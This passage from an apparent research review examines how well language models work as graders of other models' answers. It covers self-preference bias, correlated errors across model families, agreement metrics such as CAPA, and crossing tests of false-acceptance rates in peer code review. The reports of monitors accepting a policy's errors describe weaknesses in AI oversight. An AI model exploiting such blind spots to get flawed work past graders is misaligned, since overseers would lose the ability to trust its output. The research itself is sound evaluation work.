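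Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. In a new conversation, the average rating typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The ratings depended more on where the code appeared in the conversation and whether the model had actually written it. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's fix in the rater's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. They suspect that models somehow recognize their own work. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on other models' outputs will therefore probably miss the bias.

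This result also helps to interpret Tsui's, in which models usually left planted errors uncorrected even though those errors weren't their own work either. The most likely reason for the difference is that Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating and Tsui did not, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. If so, a direct request is enough to make a model judge someone else's error fairly, even when the error appears in the model's own turn, but not when the model made the error itself.

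Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Tsui's reasoning models had small blind spots, but the two results are compatible because pointing out an error unprompted is a different task from rating one's own work strictly. Khullar and colleagues tested only short conversations, so the size of the bias in the long sessions in which coding agents usually work is unknown.

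### Self-preference

A model can also favour its own work in a new conversation, where nothing marks the work as its own. In the usual experiment, the model picks the better of two anonymous answers, one of which it wrote. Khullar and colleagues credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with showing that GPT-4 can recognize its own text and with linking this ability to *self-preference*, the tendency to pick one's own answer. The tests used summaries of news articles, a task with no single correct answer.

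Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation in the same year. Judges give higher scores to text they find predictable (text with low perplexity), and a model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition. If this is right, a judge can favour its own output without recognizing it, and it should favour text from similar models too. But familiarity can't explain the drop from 0.99 to 0.89, because the fix is equally familiar in every arrangement.

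A judge that prefers its own answers may also simply be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and a strong model chose its own, it was usually right. Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem.

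But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose it is right on 96 of 100 such problems and always picks its own answer on those. On the other four, it picks its own wrong answer about 3.4 times, so only about 3% of its self-preference is undeserved. For grading, the 86% matters most because it measures nearly the same thing as a false acceptance rate on the model's own errors. Stronger models tended to have higher rates of this undeserved preference on mathematics and factual questions. Reasoning before the verdict lowered these rates.

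Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a question the judge answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so it may judge any answer to that question badly. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. Only the extra preference the judge shows for its own wrong answer, relative to this control, counts as self-preference.

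Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On one collection of news summaries like those in the 2024 work, GPT-4 was biased against its own work. It gave its own weaker summaries an average probability of 49% of being better, compared with about 67% for other models' weaker summaries. That test used GPT-5's opinion as the ground truth, which is less reliable than a known answer in mathematics. The control also weakened the case for reasoning as a remedy, since the effect of reasoning became inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased with it.

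Some large models still showed a real bias. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B did so by 19 points. These figures are based on only 58 and 50 wrong answers, respectively. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they limited the control to models that had given the same wrong answer, so a shared false belief doesn't seem to explain the remaining bias.

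### The baseline for a peer

A peer's review changes both the model and the conversation, so its baseline should be a review by the same model in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that kind of review and reports that it did better than two reviews in the original session. In Khullar's test on bug fixes, a perfect peer would appear to raise the AUROC by 0.11 when compared with same-turn self-review, but could raise it by only 0.01 over a fresh session of the same model.

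Methods that use extra computation should also be compared with others that use the same amount. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate the school word problems, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. The debate used nine responses per problem, and a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Most tasks will leave a peer more room to help than those bug fixes did. Tsui's small models corrected at most about a tenth of their own errors when the errors appeared again in a user's message, and the same model may be unable to catch many of the rest, however it reviews them. A peer could catch those, but being a different model is not enough. In Roytburg's control, judges that had failed a question were nearly as lenient towards another model's wrong answer as towards their own. A peer that fails on the same questions as the policy would therefore probably miss many of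 the errors the policy misses.

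## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

A peer that solves a problem itself can expose the policy's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Leaderboards are convenient for measuring how often models make the same mistakes, because they run many models on the same questions and some release every model's answer to every question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes using two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

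| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

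These percentages cover only the questions that both models miss. In the earlier example of two models with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4, the policy got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the peer also missed 104 of those. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 104, a program that compares their answers fails to catch 62 of the policy's errors. At the chance rate of one third, it would fail to catch 35.

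Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was higher than that of two average models by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face.

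They also tested what this does to grades, by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it is wrong itself, so

inflation of a model's score = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, a weaker model gets 400 wrong, and 150 of these are questions both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 90 of those 150, the judge accepts 90 errors. It also rejects the weaker model's right answers on the 50 questions that only the judge got wrong, so the weaker model's score comes out 4 points too high. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they plotted overrated models less accurate than itself. Judges especially overrated models from the same developer, and they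 underrated models more accurate than themselves.

### CAPA

Measuring agreement only on the questions both models get wrong ignores how often both are wrong. Agreement across all questions partly reflects accuracy, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. If two models' errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions when each is 90% accurate, and on 25% when each is 50% accurate.

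Goel and colleagues designed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct for this. A language model gives each answer option a probability, and CAPA first calculates how often two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, the chance of a match is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*.

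The second step works out the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let *m* be the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

chance agreement *e* = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)*m*

CAPA = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and negative values mean they agree less often. The maximum is 1.

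In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, two models put all their probability on one option per question, and both are 90% accurate. Each gets 10 questions wrong. Six of these are the same questions, and the models choose the same wrong option on four of them. Both are right on 86 questions, so they agree on 90 in total. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, and CAPA is 0.46. Two models with 50% accuracy that also agreed on 90 questions would have far more mistakes in common. Their chance agreement would be only 0.333, and their CAPA would be 0.85.

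CAPA's chance term and Kim's baseline both assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But nearly every model may pick the same wrong option on some questions, so even unrelated models will agree on it, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programs failed together on hard inputs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's own tendency to choose some options over others. In a small exploratory check that included three Claude models, models from different providers still shared confident errors more often than this baseline predicts.

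### Do graders favour models like themselves?

Goel and colleagues then tested whether a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes are similar to its own. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, once with the answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

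Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's marks and CAPA averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models earn higher marks and are also more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each.

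This is good evidence that similarity affects grades, but it does not give a false acceptance rate. Each mark is an average over right and wrong answers, so a similar model's higher mark could come from accepted errors or from right answers that a less similar judge would have rejected. The accuracy control also uses scores from the multiple-choice version, which may understate how well some models do without options. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) connects the bias to errors more directly, reporting that judges tend to over-endorse models with which they share failures and that measures based on failures capture this better than ordinary similarity measures.

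### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

If shared errors make graders lenient, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both tests they used and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

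Kim's regression gave the same result, but half of that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams used data from the same leaderboard. The Helm results are a more independent confirmation.

Wrong answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions will have about 24 correct answers marked wrong, or about 6% of its apparent errors. For a model that knows 95%, the figure is 38, or about 43% of its apparent errors. When two strong models both answer one of these questions correctly, they give the same answer, and the calculation counts it as a shared mistake.

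Errors in answer keys are common enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be very hard for AI, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), mistakes in MMLU-Pro's key have passed unchanged into later benchmarks. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, and found that in six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

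But faulty keys can't explain most of the agreement. In Bradley's data, a typical pair of models had about 4,600 errors in common, and nearly unanimous errors were rare. On the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied widely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines the six questions, out of 198, that a panel of four models unanimously got wrong. It excludes two as not genuine and attributes the other four to conventions or assumptions that the models share. Even those four are debatable. In one, all the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key had the same quantity per gram.

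A similar problem affects measurements on tasks without answer options. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's. For typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But any quirk in the person's rating enters both models' errors and raises the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When an event surprises everyone, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of the 0.77 probably comes from the events rather than the models. The much lower human figures suggest that surprises don't explain all of it.

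### More recent models

Most of the models in these leaderboard studies are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured 15 newer ones from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports the error correlation *r* used in the joint-failure formula. If a policy and peer are both 80% accurate, the policy gets 200 of every 1,000 questions wrong. The last two columns below use the formula to show how many of those 200 the peer would also get wrong.

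| Questions | *r*, same family | *r*, different families | Peer also fails, same family | Peer also fails, different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 124 | 113 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 104 | 101 |

Choosing a second model from another family reduces error correlation surprisingly little. The comparison may understate the benefit, because many pairs within a family, such as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, differ a lot in ability. Two models can't have a very high error correlation if one fails much more often than the other.

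Chen also compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models, which is closer to the choice between a fresh session and a peer. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the policy would get 200 of 1,000 problems wrong. A second attempt by the policy would solve 32 of those 200, while a different model would solve 93. Greater ability can't explain much of that gap, since the six models were about equally accurate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the correlation between different models was higher, at 0.59, so the advantage there would be smaller.

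Chen also tested the effect of the multiple-choice format. Options make it likelier that two wrong answers coincide, but they also let a model guess correctly when it doesn't know, so it is rarer for every model to fail. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, none was missed by every model when options were given, but ten were when the options were removed. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51% without options, so the added difficulty may explain part of the increase. Models that all fail on an open question may still give different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would reveal the difference.

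Writing computer programs is another task without multiple-choice options. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Similar writing and similar errors

Different models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They converted the responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending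 on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a form. They selected pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and form don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% used the river. Nobody has collected matching answers from people, so it is unclear how unusual that rate is.

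*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found almost no link between how much two models' open-ended answers differed in meaning and how many wrong answers they shared (a correlation of −0.02, with ability held constant). The study compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Two stronger embedding models gave only slightly better results. A strong link would have let a team choose a peer without an answer key.

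A different measure did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of responses through a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts have similar sequences of characters. They corrected for length and character frequency. Pairs further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with ability and meaning held constant. The average correlation was −0.22, too weak to predict much about a particular pair.

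### From answering to judging

In nearly all of these studies, models answer questions, whereas a grader judges someone else's answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) came closer to grading in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having 15 open models from five families judge whether the same fixed claims were true. They counted how often two models both accepted a false claim.

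Pairs of models from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%). Under a second way of reading the models' judgements, this happened slightly more often in different-family pairs than in same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

The joint-failure formula, applied to false acceptances, shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance by 1.6 points, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both false acceptance rates to 15% instead, with *r* still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. The actual gain was smaller than 1.6 points partly because the different-family pairs included some less accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues removed those models, the gain was still only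 about one point with one method and zero with the other.

Gorbett and colleagues got these family results from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, not from the models' written verdicts, and they switched off extended reasoning. The models' stated yes-or-no answers shared more errors than the classifiers did, with 13.3% joint acceptance against 9.1% when both methods accepted claims equally often. A current model that reasons before it grades might do much better. Still, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4, with a small amount of reasoning, agreed on wrong verdicts about factual statements more often than chance on all three of its datasets.

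Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without an answer key by showing each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error, because the sentences can't both be true. On three of the datasets, this proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. According to the datasets' labels, the true figure was 8% to 37%. The test can't detect the remaining errors, in which at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting its opposite.

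Even this experiment doesn't fully test grading, because neither model wrote the claims and the claims included no working. Joint acceptance also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, a much larger difference than that between same-family and different-family pairs. A team choosing a peer would therefore learn more from testing candidates on its own policy's known errors than from checking which company made each candidate.

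## Tests that cross many graders with many policies

In a crossing test, every model in a set answers the same questions and then grades every model's answers, including its own. Lu and colleagues ran one on open models in *Beyond Solving*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, and concluded that a grader helps a policy most when the two come from different families.

Lu and colleagues used 37 models. Sixteen are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other 21 were trained further to answer questions. The main comparison of graders covers only those 21, which belong to four families: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta, and DeepSeek. The researchers count the base versions as separate families, which brings the total to seven. Smaller analyses, including the retry experiment that tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvement, use twelve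 models.

Six of the nine benchmarks are existing tests of mathematics, science, social science and everyday knowledge. The other three, which Lu and colleagues generated, are Sudoku grids, logic puzzles and matrix multiplications. A grader receives the question and the policy's response, labelled as a student's answer, then reasons step by step and judges the answer correct or incorrect. A model grading itself gets the same prompt and no other history, so this "self-verification" is a fresh-session review.

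### Self, same family and different family

Graders accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than from other families. Verifier gain was largest when the grader and the policy came from different families. The gap was widest for the strongest reasoning models, which gained least from grading themselves and most from a grader in another family.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether similarity between models' solutions explains the pattern. They converted the twelve models' solutions to embeddings and measured the similarity of each pair of models, 24 pairs from the same family and 108 from different families. Graders accepted more of a policy's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Among different-family pairs, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

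Only 54 of the 108 "different family" pairs combine two separately developed lines of models, and each of those includes a Llama model. In the other 54, both models descend from Alibaba's work, because Alibaba developed Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. The similarity result doesn't depend on these family labels, so it is the better guide to choosing a peer.

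### Models that check themselves while answering

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from grading their own answers, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not. Lu and colleagues link this to whether the models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a second check to find. They searched each answer for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

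A phrase search is a crude measure of checking, since a model can write "wait" without really checking its work, or check its work without saying so. An unprompted check can also make the next one less useful even if it fixes nothing. The rechecks in Kang's study rarely fixed anything, and a fresh session may miss the remaining errors for the same reason.

Reasoning training raised accuracy over the base models by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-grading, but it increased the gain when they graded other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

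Training could produce this result without making a model any blinder to its own mistakes, because it changes which mistakes are left to grade. Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and, as its own grader, accepts 20 of those errors. Training then fixes 30 of the 40, including 18 that the grader used to reject. The grader accepts eight of the ten errors left, so its false acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 80%, even though it judges every answer as it did before. In the different-family comparison, training improves the grader while the policies stay much the same, so the grader's greater ability alone would produce a larger gain.

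### Tasks where checking is easier than answering

Relative to how well the models answered, graders did best on Sudoku, the logic puzzles and the two mathematics benchmarks. These tasks also had the largest gains in all three pairings.

The logic puzzles are instances of 3SAT. Each is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not d", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold. With eight letters there are 256 combinations to search, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass down the list. The obvious way to check a matrix product is to multiply the matrices again, which saves no work. Factual questions are harder still to check, because a grader that doesn't know the fact can't work it out from the answer.

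Gains on the knowledge benchmarks were lower, even when the grader and policy came from different families. This fits the finding by Gorbett and colleagues that models from different families accept many of the same false claims. A peer can still help with a factual question if it has learned something the policy hasn't, which is how Gemini caught the swapped fuel reserves. Sudoku and 3SAT don't need a model grader, because a short program can check the answers perfectly. The gains on mathematics matter more in practice, although Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on similar competition problems.

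*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. This is compatible with Lu's result because that result ranks tasks against one another.

### Weaker policies leave more room for gain

In the headline comparison, the policies differ in ability as well as family, and Lu and colleagues don't hold the policy's accuracy constant. When a strong model grades itself, it grades a strong policy, but its different-family figure is an average over every policy outside its family, many of which are much weaker.

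By the gain formula, a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, yields a gain of 4.2 points on a policy with 90% accuracy and 14.3 points on one with 50% accuracy. The grader is unbiased, but a table comparing self-grading with peer grading would show a large advantage for peers. The same effect would make weak models look good at grading themselves, which is roughly what Lu and colleagues found for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

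Weaker policies also make errors that are easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They measured how well graders caught errors using only the questions that every policy sometimes got wrong, so that the policies' errors came from the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the grader, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly all the graders showed the same pattern. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models carried an early mistake through consistently. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise found that stronger models' wrong answers were harder for other models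 to recognize.

In Zhou's results, GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger Gemma was 10.3 points more accurate before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate after, so the smaller one gained 7.8 points more from filtering. GPT-4o is unrelated to both models, so family can't explain any of that difference.

The comparison between same-family and different-family graders is less affected by this problem. Qwen3-32B's same-family policies are all smaller Qwen3 models, so they leave room for gain too. But small Qwen3 models are probably still more accurate than small Llama models, so some of the problem remains.

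The similarity result holds up better. As a second measure of similarity, Lu and colleagues used the average log probability that a grader assigns to each token of a policy's solutions. Some text is predictable to every model, so they subtracted each policy's average across all graders. The adjusted score measures how much more predictable a grader finds a policy's text than graders do on average. Each policy's scores now average about zero, so a weak policy can't score as dissimilar from every grader, and its extra room for gain can't produce much of the correlation. Across families, greater similarity still went with more false acceptances and less gain. The adjustment does not control for differences in ability between graders, which is also needed.

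*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six small vision models grade their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a new conversation and without being told which model had answered. The statistical analysis accounted for some graders being lenient in general and for some policies making errors that are hard for any grader to catch. All six graders were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a grader that would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

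A model may accept its own wrong answers even if it doesn't favour its own work, because, as in the studies of self-preference, those answers come from questions it finds hard. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the same model to solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The cause hardly matters to a team choosing a grader, because a different model rejects more of the policy's errors either way. A team can get part of this benefit without a second model. Jin and colleagues designed a procedure in which one session of a model turns the doubt about an answer into a specific question about the image, and another session answers that question without seeing the disputed answer. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative they tried that worked independently of the disputed answer.

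These are small open models doing a task they are poorly suited to. They accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and their false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. Jin's comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors also leaves out correct answers. A grader that rejects more of other models' wrong answers might also reject more of their right answers, which would make the extra rejections much less useful.

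### Frontier models and long coding tasks

Two crossings from 2026 use much stronger models, and neither gives simple support to the rule that a different family is better.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 in every combination on 116 programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

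| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved by 18.1 points when Claude reviewed them and by 12.9 points when a fresh session of GPT-5.5 did, a difference of six problems out of 116. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any review. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse, fixing three failing programs but breaking 13 that worked. In one case it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed.

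Only Claude improved the other model's work, which suggests that ability is the main explanation. Claude working alone was also more accurate than the better mixed pair, at about half the cost per problem. The results are hard to apply to grading for two reasons. The reviewer had to submit a program and could not just approve the draft, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. Also, at least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing program from reading the code, so GPT-5.5's starting score may understate its programming ability.

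The coding experiment by Cuadron and Gupta is closer to true peer grading, because the reviewers accept or reject finished work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers could run the code and write tests. The table shows results for four of the ten reviewers. The last column can be calculated from the other two, and accepting at random would give 50% there because half of the code was correct.

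| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 51% |

These graders are very weak, even though several are among the best coding models available. The errors were hard to catch, since the model that wrote each program had normally tested it and reported it finished. Nearly all the reviewers also wrote tests that ran the code, but even Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. Some rejections of "correct" code may have been justified by faults that the hidden tests missed, though it is hard to believe that such faults explain half of the rejections.

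The three GPT reviewers were stricter with other models' code than with their own, but not much better at telling correct code from wrong code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code, a larger difference than most studies of self-preference report. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. Their false acceptance rate was 30 to 36 points lower on other models' code and their true acceptance rate was 27 to 31 points lower, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. False acceptances alone can therefore mislead about whether a model reviews other models' code better than its own.

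Opus 5.5 is a partial exception. It accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models' wrong code, and it rejected so little correct code overall that greater strictness toward other models' code can't explain the whole difference. On those figures, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong code was at least six points wider for other models' code than for its own. But this comparison has the same problem as Lu's averages, because Opus 5.5 was the best coder of the ten and Zhou's results suggest that weaker authors' errors are easier to catch.

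*LLMs as a Jury* reports a result that looks more favourable to mixing models. On all seven benchmarks, agreement among models from other families picked better answers from DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. This compares several models with one, so the gain could come from the number of opinions as well as their variety.

A grader's strictness also varies with the type of task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared frontier models' verdicts with people's on tasks that AI agents had carried out. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict, often treating optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial reasoning and near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A team that moves a grader from code to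 research reports would need to remeasure both of the grader's acceptance rates.

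## Evidence on how capable the peer must be

In the crossing tests, the most helpful grader was often just the strongest model, as when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs. A leading lab may not have a stronger model to grade its newest one, so it needs to know whether an equally capable peer is enough, and whether a weaker peer with different knowledge would also work.

### One model's surprise at another's answer

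Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with very different gaps in ability. Their main score is the peer's perplexity on the policy's answer, which they call *cross-model perplexity*:

cross-model perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*ₜ )

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability the peer gives to token *t*. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the peer gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.05. The product is 0.04, its square root is 0.2, and the perplexity is 1/0.2, or 5. If both tokens had a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1.25. One surprising token is enough to raise the perplexity of a short answer, but it has less effect on a long one.

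A second score, *cross-model entropy*, measures how uncertain the peer is at each position, regardless of which token the policy wrote. If the peer gives "1941" a probability of 0.95 and "1942" a probability of 0.05, its entropy is low even when the policy wrote "1942", the answer the peer rated unlikely.

The seven models in the experiment were small by current standards, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the policy's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about its answer. A bigger gap in accuracy between peer and policy did not detectably improve AUROC (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). Gorbett and Jana conclude that on questions like these a peer needs different training but not greater ability.

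The most evenly matched pairs don't support that conclusion. The reported correlation matches a calculation that leaves out the two pairs whose accuracy differed by five points or less. With all 15 pairs, the correlation rises to 0.32, which is still too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. The experiment also used GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions), one with supporting passages and one without. Across all four tests, only five pairs were within five points of each other, and the policy's own entropy did better than the peer's perplexity in all five.

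| Test | Policy and its accuracy | Peer and its accuracy | AUROC, policy's own entropy | AUROC, cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral 7B, 56% | OLMo 7B, 56% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MMLU | Qwen 0.5B, 42% | Llama 1B, 43% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
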